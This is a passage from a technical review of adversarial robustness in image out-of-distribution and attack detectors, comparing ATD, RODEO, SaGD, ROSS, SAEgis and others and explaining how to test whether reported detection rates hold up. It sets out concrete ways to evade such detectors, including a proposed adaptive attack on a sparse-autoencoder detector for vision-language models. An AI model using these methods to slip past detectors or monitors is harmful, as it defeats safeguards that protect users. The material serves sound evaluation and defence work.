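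The first two rows of the table pair a vision transformer, a large network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with two scores. The other rows show defences that rely on adversarial training. HAT loses less accuracy on clean images than standard adversarial training does. OSAD adds layers that remove noise and trains the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones. ALOE and ATOM include OOD images in training, and ATD, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues designed, also generates artificial ones. OpenMax is a score that replaces softmax with a layer calibrated for each class.

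| Detector | No attack | Ordinary inputs attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
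| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The transformer and ATOM have the best results on clean images but collapse most completely under attack. False alarms are easy to cause with the transformer's Mahalanobis score, probably because almost any change to an image moves its features away from the class means. OOD images are easier to hide from its softmax confidence score, because an attacker only needs to raise one logit.

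Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier methods do worse than random detection. That is true when the attacker alters both ordinary and OOD inputs, which effectively doubles the budget. They acknowledge in an appendix that attacking only one kind is more realistic. Engineers normally set the threshold on clean ordinary inputs, so the results for attacks on OOD inputs alone are the ones that matter for missed detections. Several defences stay slightly above 0.5, the score for random detection, under these attacks. With half the budget, 4/255, and only OOD inputs attacked, HAT scored 0.741 and ATD 0.919, compared with only 0.571 for the transformer with the Mahalanobis score.

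Even ATD's AUROC of 0.862 is hard to turn into a detection rating. If the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and the detector catches a share t of the attacked OOD inputs, each caught input scores higher than at least 95% of the ordinary ones, so the AUROC is at least 0.95t. With an AUROC of 0.862, t is therefore at most 0.91, and the detector misses at least 9% of the attacked inputs. It could miss far more, because an OOD input just below the threshold still scores higher than most ordinary inputs and keeps the AUROC high.

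### Near-OOD images and the strength of the tests

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With only the OOD images attacked, ATD scored 0.985 on flowers and 0.726 on TinyImageNet. It did worst on CIFAR-100, which was not part of the average. Researchers call these images near-OOD because they match CIFAR-10 in size and style but show other classes. ATD's AUROC on them was 0.820 without an attack, 0.641 with the CIFAR-100 images attacked and 0.380 with both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images attacked. When ATD was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its AUROC was only 0.575 without an attack.

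Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had already drawn attention to this case. Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite it as evidence that a small change can make an ordinary input look anomalous, or the reverse. Near-OOD inputs are also a realistic safety concern, because an unknown animal on a road resembles the training data much more than a handwritten digit does.

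ATD and ATOM faced attacks of 100 PGD steps and the other detectors faced 10, so the comparison does not favor ATD. Results levelled off by 10 steps for HAT and OSAD, and by 50 for ATD. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688. However, each PGD attack used a single random starting point, and more restarts might have found more effective adversarial images.

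Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested whether images that fool other detectors fool ATD. They attacked seven of the other detectors with the fast gradient sign method, because single-step attacks tend to transfer better, and passed the images to ATD. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, ATD's AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928. The transferred images did much less damage than the direct attack, whereas they might have done more if ATD's design had merely obscured its gradients. The most harmful images were those made against HAT, whose network ATD uses to extract features. The test did not include a substitute copy of ATD, so it provides little evidence about how ATD would perform against an attacker who knows its design but not its weights.

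### Attacking the classifier tests the wrong thing

The OSAD paper reported that the method was robust, but it tested only attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared these with attacks on the detector, using the same CIFAR-10 images and leaving the OOD images unaltered.

| | OSAD, classifier attacked | OSAD, detector attacked | ATD, classifier attacked | ATD, detector attacked |
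| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| Detection AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 | 0.918 | 0.837 |

OSAD's detection AUROC was 0.827 without an attack. Attacking the classifier hardly changed it, but attacking the detector reduced it almost to chance. An attack on the classifier pushes an image from one known class towards another, and the image can look familiar to the detector throughout. A test of an OOD detector must therefore use an attack that optimises the detector's own score.

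The columns for the attacked classifier show a more serious problem for detecting silent failures. ATD's system mislabelled 38% of the attacked ordinary images, yet the detector ranked ordinary images against OOD ones nearly as well as before. It mostly continued to treat the mislabelled images as familiar. This is intended, because a slightly altered photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so flagging it would count as an error. A robust OOD detector can therefore stop an attacker from getting a knee image accepted, yet still accept an X-ray altered to produce a wrong diagnosis. These AUROC values don't justify detection credit against the second attack.

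### Adversarial training with outliers

Ordinary adversarial training improves robustness only around the training images and does not prepare the network for attacked OOD inputs. ALOE addresses this by adding a set of OOD images, which researchers call outliers, to the training:

minimise E_in[ max J(x′, y) ] + λ · E_out[ max J(x′, u) ]

E_in and E_out are averages over the ordinary images and the outliers, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Each "max" is a PGD attack that searches within the budget around the image for the x′ with the highest loss. Training then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on that x′. The target y is the correct label of an ordinary image, and the target u, used for outliers, gives every class the same probability.

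With ten classes, the loss against the uniform distribution u is 2.3 when the network assigns all classes equal probability, and 5.5 when it assigns one class 98% and divides the rest evenly. The attack therefore searches for the change that makes the network most confident about an outlier, and training reduces the network's confidence on that changed outlier. If training succeeds, an attacked outlier gets a softmax score (one minus the highest class probability) of about 0.9, the maximum with ten classes.

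The ALOE paper used a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE at 8/255, and its score still dropped to 0.538 when they attacked only the OOD inputs. They argue that the method works only if the training outliers closely resemble the OOD inputs it will meet later, which is rarely the case. ATOM trains on the least suspicious-looking outliers from a large collection. The ATOM paper considered only attacks on OOD inputs, which explains the method's poor result when the attacker alters ordinary ones. ATOM also failed against attacks on OOD inputs at the larger budget.

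ATD trains a separate network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q that an input is familiar. A second network, the generator g, produces artificial outliers from random numbers z and learns to fool the discriminator. The discriminator's goal is:

maximise E_in[ log min q(h(x′)) ] + a · E_out[ log(1 − max q(h(x′))) ] + (1 − a) · E_z[ log(1 − q(g(z))) ]

Here h is a network, already trained with HAT, that turns an image into a list of features. For each ordinary image, an attack finds the x′ that the discriminator scores as least familiar, and the discriminator learns to recognise it. For each real outlier, an attack finds the x′ that scores as most familiar, and the discriminator learns to reject it. The constant a, set to 0.5 in the experiments, divides the weight between real and artificial outliers. The generator produces features instead of images because features have far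 fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. Its outputs need no further attack because it is already trained to fool the discriminator.

Most of ATD's robustness depends on the features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced h with an ordinarily trained network, the AUROC with both kinds of input attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. With the robust features but an ordinarily trained discriminator, it was 0.511.

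### Outliers that resemble the training data

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue in *RODEO* that training outliers should be varied and should lie close to the ordinary images without belonging to the same classes. A simplified version of their mathematical argument represents each image by one number. Ordinary images average 0 and the OOD images encountered in use average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector puts its threshold halfway between 0 and the average of its training outliers. An attacker can shift any image's number by 0.5.

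If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the threshold is 2 and the detector misses 7% of the attacked OOD images. If they are centred on 6, the threshold is 3 and it misses 31%. At 8, it misses 69%. Distant outliers make the training task easier but leave a wide gap in which the detector accepts unfamiliar images. Variety matters because outliers on one side of the ordinary images don't help the detector place the boundary on the other side.

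RODEO generates outliers to fit each training set. It finds words close to the names of the known classes, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". An image generator then removes the noise from a noisy version of an ordinary image while a CLIP model guides the result towards one of these descriptions. A filter removes images that still match the original class, and the classifier learns the remaining outliers as one extra class through adversarial training.

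Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both ordinary and OOD inputs with 1,000 PGD steps and ten random restarts, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. RODEO kept an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.684 for ATD and 0.051 for ATOM. The extra steps and restarts lowered ATD's average by less than 0.01, which makes its earlier result more credible. The small gap between RODEO and ATD understates RODEO's lead, because only RODEO's average includes the difficult CIFAR-100 images. Over the eight datasets common to both, RODEO averages 0.735 and ATD 0.684.

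RODEO's largest gains, however, were on scenes and birds. On attacked CIFAR-100 images it scored 0.378, almost the same as ATD's 0.371, even though its outliers should help most with near-OOD images like these. Both detectors do worse than chance on CIFAR-100 when the attacker can alter both in-distribution and OOD inputs.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested photographs of manufactured parts, which are closer to the images from the factory camera described earlier. PatchCore, a leading defect detector, had an AUROC of 0.996 on clean photographs, but an attack with a budget of only 2/255 reduced this to 0.065. RODEO did only slightly better under attack, at 0.149, and much worse on clean photographs, at 0.615. On CT scans of the head, the same attack budget reduced RODEO's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.686. A result on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to how well the same method will protect a particular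 product.

The generated outliers don't provide robustness by themselves. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained RODEO without attacks, its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rose from 0.756 to 0.830 on clean images but was 0 under attack.

### A geometric defence with weaker tests

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) try to do without outliers, which take effort to collect or generate. Their method, SaGD, places images in two curved feature spaces, where images of the same class form tight groups. It uses adversarial training on ordinary images and favours weights for which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. The detector scores an input by the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

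Li and colleagues report both AUROC and FPR95, averaged over six OOD datasets, with a budget of 8/255 and CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data.

| Condition | ATD, AUROC | SaGD, AUROC | ATD, FPR95 | SaGD, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.942 | 0.958 | 27% | 22% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.796 | 0.947 | 57% | 29% |
| Average of no attack and five attacks | 0.874 | 0.948 | 43% | 28% |

SaGD looks much more robust than ATD, but the attacks appear to be standard attacks on the classifier, which do not optimise the distance that SaGD uses as its score. The results fit this reading. The fast gradient sign method lowered SaGD's AUROC to 0.930, a larger drop than ten steps of PGD caused with the same budget, and the Carlini–Wagner attack did not lower it at all. When an attack optimises the score directly, many small steps should normally do at least as much damage as one large step. Li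 and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They call these attacks adaptive, but adjusting the step size does not target the detector. OSAD also looked robust until it was tested with an attack on its score.

The FPR95 column shows that even without an attack, ATD accepted 27% of OOD images and SaGD 22%. If each accepted image led to a dangerous failure, both detectors would already have D = 10 on the medical rating scale.

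### Sixteen add-on detectors against unaware attacks

ATD and SaGD should accept a slightly altered ordinary image. Lorenz and colleagues instead test whether sixteen post-hoc detectors raise an alarm when an attack has fooled the classifier. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, so this is the easiest version of the test. In the table, an AUROC of 1 means the detector ranked every attacked image as more suspicious than every clean one. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The budget for PGD was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, where the classifier was a ResNet-50.

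| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 1.000 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |

On ImageNet, the softmax and energy detectors rated PGD-attacked images as more in-distribution than clean ones, although the attack was not optimized to do this. Both detectors do better against DeepFool. As with the uncertainty estimates, this is because DeepFool stops near the class boundary, while PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed.

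Only the plain and relative Mahalanobis distance detectors offered partial protection. The relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data. The plain version separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly on ImageNet but was no better than chance against DeepFool. An attacker who knows about the detector can also lower the distance directly, and in tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the detector then accepted at least 97% of successful attacks. Near-perfect detection of an attack that doesn't target the detector therefore doesn't justify credit against an attacker who can choose a different one.

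Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. Developers would first test against strong standard attacks, then use larger datasets and more varied networks, then devise a strategy for countering the attacks, and finally test against adaptive attacks. They want every new OOD detector to undergo at least the first level. They include adaptive attacks for completeness but do not consider withstanding them the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. In their view, detectors tend to do well on either natural changes or attacks, but rarely both.

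That is a reasonable position for someone designing a detector for fog or unknown animals, and it would be wasteful to reject such a detector because an attacker could evade it. But a safety analyst who accepts this position can claim credit only for detecting natural OOD inputs, and has to find another protection against deliberate ones.

### The price in ordinary detection

Adversarial training can improve results under attack and still make a system less safe if it weakens detection of the natural OOD inputs that the system meets every day. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the broadest evidence on how training affects OOD detection without attacks. The study tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 versions of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The versions differed only in training method, and adversarial training was one of the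 methods.

Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD detection improves with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network. Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also makes detection better. Most of the networks below that level had received adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and narrows the differences between logits. Above 76%, newer training methods made the classifier more accurate but detection slightly worse on average. Some of these methods make the features of different images more alike, so ordinary and OOD inputs overlap more.

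The effect depends strongly on the detector. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely with the training method. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, ranked second and was much more consistent. But GRAM did no better than chance at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50 compared with 0.85 for softmax confidence. GRAM would be a poor choice if the safety analysis depends on the detector catching errors on familiar inputs.

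A published AUROC thus applies only to one detector on one trained network. If engineers retrain the classifier to make it harder to attack, they have to measure ordinary coverage again, even if the detector's formula stays the same.

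## Judging whether a reported detection rate can be believed

A high detection rate under attack means that someone searched for inputs that get past the detector and found few, either because few exist or because the search was poor. Most of the detectors described so far looked robust until a second team searched better. A reviewer can't design a new attack for every paper or supplier's report, but can check the document for several signs of a poor search. Two further tests help when a claim matters enough to justify the time.

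### Signs of a weak attack

A reviewer should first check that the attack follows the gradient of the same score that the product uses, including any averaging, random noise and additional networks. If it doesn't, the result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or knows only part of it. This check is quick and often decisive. OSAD, for instance, looked robust only because its original tests attacked the classifier.

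Most of the other signs go back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which showed that many defences only hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. One sign is an attack that still fails with a very large budget. As with the speech detector described earlier, an attacker without a limit can swap in a genuine input from another class, so success should approach 100% as the budget grows. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) describes a detector for MNIST digits that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9. The average digit is closer than that to some digit of another class, so an attacker could have made such a swap within the budget.

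More computation should eventually stop helping the attacker. If the detection rate is still falling at the largest number of steps, restarts or noise samples tested, the attack wasn't finished and the true rate is lower. ATD passed this check because a much longer attack with more restarts hardly changed its result. Randomised defences need particular care. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a post on the CleverHans machine-learning security blog, reports that standard attacks often beat such defences without any averaging, but only when they take more and smaller steps.

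A direct attack on the real system should also do at least as much damage as one transferred from another model. An attacker with full access can always try the transferred image too, so if the direct attack does worse, something has gone wrong with its search. The same is true if it does worse than random guessing or a single large step. Poor scaling of the loss alone can cause this failure, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to attack the dropout detector.

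Finally, the report has to give the false alarm rate at the threshold that produced the detection rate, because a detector that rejects every input also catches every attack. Accuracy on a test set of half clean and half attacked images can hide the false alarm rate, since 95% accuracy can mean no misses and 10% false alarms, or 10% misses and no false alarms.

### What a robust detector would imply

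A reviewer can also check whether a detection claim is too good to be true by comparing it with results for classifiers, which have a long record of independent attacks. Detectors have no comparable benchmark. The comparison is possible because Tramèr's theorem shows that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be converted into a classifier, though a computationally inefficient one, that is robust to perturbations half that size.

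Consider a system that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The theorem states that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images. Given a possibly attacked image z, the classifier works as follows:

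1. Run the system on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

To prove this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is certain to find an image the system accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of z. The search might find another accepted image w first, but w is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so w is at most ε from x. Its label is therefore correct by the definition of robustness.

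For example, with ε = 8, suppose the attacker changes a pixel value from 100 to 104. The search covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and nothing more than 8 away from it. The same argument is used in coding theory to show that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier's answer changes anywhere within ε/2 of that image. If computing time doesn't matter, detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

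This classifier would take too much computing time to run in practice, because step 2 searches every possible small change to thousands of pixel values. Even with unlimited computation, it would be surprising if it were much more robust than practical classifiers. Tramèr knows of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and the evidence suggests that data is the bottleneck. Adversarially trained classifiers already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new ones, and the construction uses no data beyond what went into the detector.

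To apply the theorem, a reviewer first turns the reported rates into a robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had an ordinary error rate of 5%, a miss rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 20% under attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 4. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at a distortion of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The implied accuracy may be even higher than 56%, because adding the three rates counts some images twice.

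Tramèr did this for fourteen published detectors. The reported detection rates for twelve of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time, most of them by a wide margin. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Detector | Claimed budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | L2 distortion 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
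| Feinman and colleagues, 2017 | L2 distortion 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 2018 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier, 2019 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Odds test, 2019 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make these claims plausible. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at a budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, with a robust accuracy of about 74%. The Mahalanobis claim implies 81% at 10/255 and the generative classifier's claim implies 80% at 13/255, so both would beat the top model even though they allow larger attack budgets. A claim of more than 74% robust accuracy at 16/255 for a new CIFAR-10 detector would also imply a classifier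 better than any on the leaderboard.

A claim can pass this check and still be wrong. The odds test's implied accuracy was unremarkable, yet attacks later designed for it cut its detection rate to almost zero. The theorem also doesn't cover OOD inputs, because they have no correct label, and it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size does not. The conversion needs error rates at a fixed threshold, so an AUROC alone isn't enough. And because the theorem doesn't account for computing time, it can't rule out a practical detector that is far more robust than any practical classifier.

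Many of the fourteen papers also have a fair defence. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read those results as estimates of the worst case. If a paper claims only to catch those attacks, the contradiction arises only when someone quotes its detection rate as protection against an attacker who adapts, which is how a safety analysis would use it.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

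The theorem can make a claim look suspicious, but it doesn't show where the evaluation went wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests the attack by planting an adversarial example that the attack should find.

To test whether an attack is strong enough, an evaluator takes a clean image and draws two groups of random variations around it, one well inside the perturbation budget and one exactly at its edge. The evaluator keeps the defended network unchanged up to its last layer and trains a new last layer to tell the groups apart, continuing only if it does so without error. The new network gives the clean image one label and the edge images the other, so every edge image is an adversarial example within the budget. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this new network. If the attack often finds no adversarial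 example, its failure on the defended network is no evidence that the defended network is robust. To pass, the attack must succeed on at least 95% of images.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the testers keep drawing new edge images until the detector accepts them, and the attack has to change the label without being flagged. But the detector was built for a different task and may reject almost nothing in this one, so an attack could pass while ignoring it. The inverted version therefore uses edge images that the detector flags, and the attack has to change the label and be flagged. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both versions.

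Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the planted-example test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. In the original evaluation of one of these two, a classifier, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's internal normalisation change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

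The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its designers' attack targeted only the classifier and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that fools the classifier while imitating the internal features of a genuine image. It scored 99% on the test and cut the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. One flawed evaluation passed even though it aimed away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which corrected some images the network had misclassified. The test can't reveal this mistake because the two labels always agree in the planted task. Another flawed evaluation passed because the task was so easy that random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore report how often random guessing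 succeeds and make the task as hard as they can while a good attack can still solve it.

An attack may break a defence and still fail the test. The attack that Bryniarski and colleagues used on the honeypot defence failed it, which suggests that a stronger attack exists. The standard test assumes an ordinary last layer, so a system that ends differently, such as in a nearest-neighbour search, needs its own version of the test.

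### A close reading of ROSS

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, an add-on for existing OOD scores that needs no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to each of 25 copies of an image and computes the existing score for every copy. The idea is that scores of familiar images stay stable under noise, while those of unfamiliar images fluctuate.

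The scores here measure familiarity, so high means safe. Let m be the median of the 25 scores and s their spread, measured as the median distance from m. Let F₉₅ be the level that 95% of familiar images exceed with their median. Then

F(x) = min(F₉₅, m) + max(0, m − F₉₅) · (1 + λ/s), with λ = 0.05

Suppose F₉₅ is 0.60. An image with a median of 0.80 and a spread of 0.02 scores 0.60 + 0.20 × 3.5 = 1.30. If its spread is 0.10, it scores 0.90. An image with a median of 0.50 scores 0.50 whatever its spread, so being stable does not raise an unfamiliar image's score.

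The main tests use 40-step PGD, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six OOD datasets. The existing score is GEN, which is based on the entropy of the class probabilities. The attacks in the table try to make OOD images look familiar.

| Budget | GEN, AUROC | ROSS, AUROC | GEN, OOD images accepted | ROSS, OOD images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0.569 | 0.788 | 93% | 59% |
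| 4/255 | 0.241 | 0.716 | 99% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 0.035 | 0.543 | 100% | 88% |

The gain at 8/255 looks large, from 3.5% to 54.3% in the paper's units. Results are similar for attacks meant to cause false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.260 for GEN and 0.569 for ROSS.

However, ROSS fails the first check. In both columns, the attack follows the gradient of GEN for the image without noise. This attacks GEN's deployed score directly, but it is only a transfer attack on ROSS because it doesn't account for the median or the spread. Much of the difference between the columns could come from this mismatch.

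The effect of the noise level doesn't settle the matter.

| Noise level | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD images attacked at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 (used in the main tests) | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

More noise might make the detector more robust, but it also makes the median less like the score of the noise-free image, so an attack on that score transfers less well to the median. Either effect would produce much the same table. At the highest noise level, the attack does little damage mainly because the detector hardly works even without an attack.

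Stoica and colleagues report an adaptive attack in an appendix. It targeted ROSS by averaging gradients over five noisy copies of the image, with a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the one on plain GEN. The AUROC ended about 0.03 higher, and the detector accepted about 7 percentage points fewer OOD images. Stoica and colleagues conclude that the main tests aren't too optimistic.

A sceptical reviewer would conclude instead that the adaptive attack wasn't working. An attacker who knows ROSS can run the attack on GEN first, start the adaptive attack from the resulting image, and keep whichever of the two images ROSS scores as more in-distribution. Apart from random variation in the score, this can't do worse than the attack on GEN. A worse result therefore points to a fault in the search and doesn't measure how robust ROSS is.

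Stoica and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, the gradient of the plain score is precise, whereas averaging over noise gives a highly variable estimate. Second, they cite research, summarised by CleverHans, which found that averaging helps only when a defence is sufficiently random. They put the threshold at a noise level of 0.5, and ROSS uses 0.1.

Both points are reasonable, and they make it plausible that averaging would gain little, but they don't explain a loss that a better starting point would have prevented. The research also found that standard attacks need more and smaller steps to do well against random defences, and 40 steps may not be enough. The variable gradient is a practical problem with known remedies. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which Stoica and colleagues cite for this difficulty, presents an attack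 designed for smoothed classifiers. Training against that attack substantially improved the classifiers' provable robustness.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests another reason why an attack that averages gradients can look weak. It studies defences that clean each input with a random image generator. The averaged gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the random draw that the system used, so the averaging attack was in effect a transfer attack. This hardly applies to ROSS, because a median over many copies depends little on any one draw. Under the attack on GEN at 8/255, the AUROC stayed between 0.543 and 0.548 whether ROSS used 5 copies or 100.

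The appendix adds that attacks without access to gradients couldn't reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255. This isn't reassuring either, because the attack on GEN had already lowered the AUROC from 0.847 to 0.543 at that budget, so the gradient-free attacks were weaker.

### Attacks that would settle the question

A better test would target the median and the spread together. One difficulty is that with 25 copies the exact median is the score of a single copy, so its gradient ignores the other 24. The exact spread has much the same problem. An attacker can replace them with smooth versions that draw on all copies and maximise

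A(x′) = m̃(x′) − μ · s̃(x′)

Here m̃ is an average that gives more weight to copies near the middle, s̃ is the average distance from m̃, and μ sets how much the spread counts. The attack needs these approximations only to find its direction. The tester then judges each image by the real ROSS score, computed with fresh noise.

The best μ depends on the threshold. F(x) exceeds F₉₅ exactly when the median does, so if the product's threshold is F₉₅, the spread doesn't affect what it accepts. An attacker can then set μ to zero and raise the median alone. The spread matters only at stricter thresholds and in the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Without an attack, ROSS accepted 46% of OOD images and the median alone accepted 54%. This difference should be possible only if the threshold in those tests was stricter than F₉₅.

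The attack should start from the best image found by the attack on GEN, take perhaps 1,000 small steps, and try 25, 100 and 400 noisy copies per step to test whether more copies help. A second version should use the same 25 noise patterns for both the attack and the score. This removes the randomness, so if the attack still fails, either its search is poor or the detector really is resistant, and a planted example could distinguish the two. If the attack succeeds with fixed noise but fails with fresh noise, the protection comes from the randomness.

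A randomized detector offers less protection than its per-attempt detection rate suggests if the attacker can try again. An image with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt will pass at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns of this in its title. A reviewer should ask whether a reported rate is per attempt or per attacker.

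If the AUROC at 8/255 stayed near 0.54 after all this, the claim that smoothing makes OOD scores more robust would be much stronger. That result would still not justify detection credit against hidden OOD inputs, because ROSS accepted 88% of them in its own tests at that budget and 46% with no attack.

### Two more detectors reported to survive

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) reports that adaptive attacks lowered its detector's detection rate to 85% at worst. A 15% miss rate would be low enough to move D below 10 on the medical rating scale, so the figure is worth checking. The detector records how far and in what direction each block of the network moves an image's features. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then classifies the movement as normal or abnormal.

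Karkar and colleagues tried two attacks on CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network but that the detector flagged. The first attack used only the detector's decision on whether to flag an image. It got 16.5% of 1,700 such images past the detector on an ordinary network, and 6.8% on a network with their special training. The second attack used knowledge of which features the detector relies on. It succeeded on 14%, but they report it only for the specially trained network. The 85% detection rate therefore applies only to that network. On the ordinary network, the first attack alone reduced the detection rate to about 82%.

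These low success rates are a warning sign. Both attacks kept the changes small but had no fixed limit on their size. An attacker could therefore start from a genuine image of the wrong class, which the detector would usually accept, and move it towards the original for as long as it still passes. Such an attack would rarely fail. Unlike the 85% figure, it would also show how much distortion an attacker needs to get past the detector.

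The second attack was also harder than necessary because it first searched for feature values that the forest accepts and then for an image that produces them, although no such image may exist nearby. If the attack had copied the features of a genuine image, at least one image would be known to produce them. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could probably be stronger and suggest a method designed for random forests or a different loss. They argue that a joint attack is difficult because the forest has no gradient, but Bryniarski and colleagues got around a similar obstacle by replacing a detector's final classifier with a small neural network.

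The false alarm rates also need checking. For attacks used in training, the text gives rates always below 5%, but the detailed results show rates up to 7.0%. For unseen attacks, the false alarm rates reach 9.5%.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which detects attacked images given to models that answer questions about images. SAEgis uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. At each of three layers, it picks the 256 features that attacked images activate more than clean ones do, and it flags an image that activates too many of them. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, SAEgis caught between 91 and 100 of 100 attacked images.

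All three attacks in these tests are designed to change the model's description of the image, and none is designed to avoid activating the 256 features. Testing on an attack that was absent from training shows that the detector generalises to attackers who don't know about it, but it isn't an adaptive test. An adaptive attacker would add the strength of each of those features to the attack's loss, since strength has a useful gradient and the number of active features doesn't. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because the underlying model is public and, according to the paper, the autoencoders will be released.

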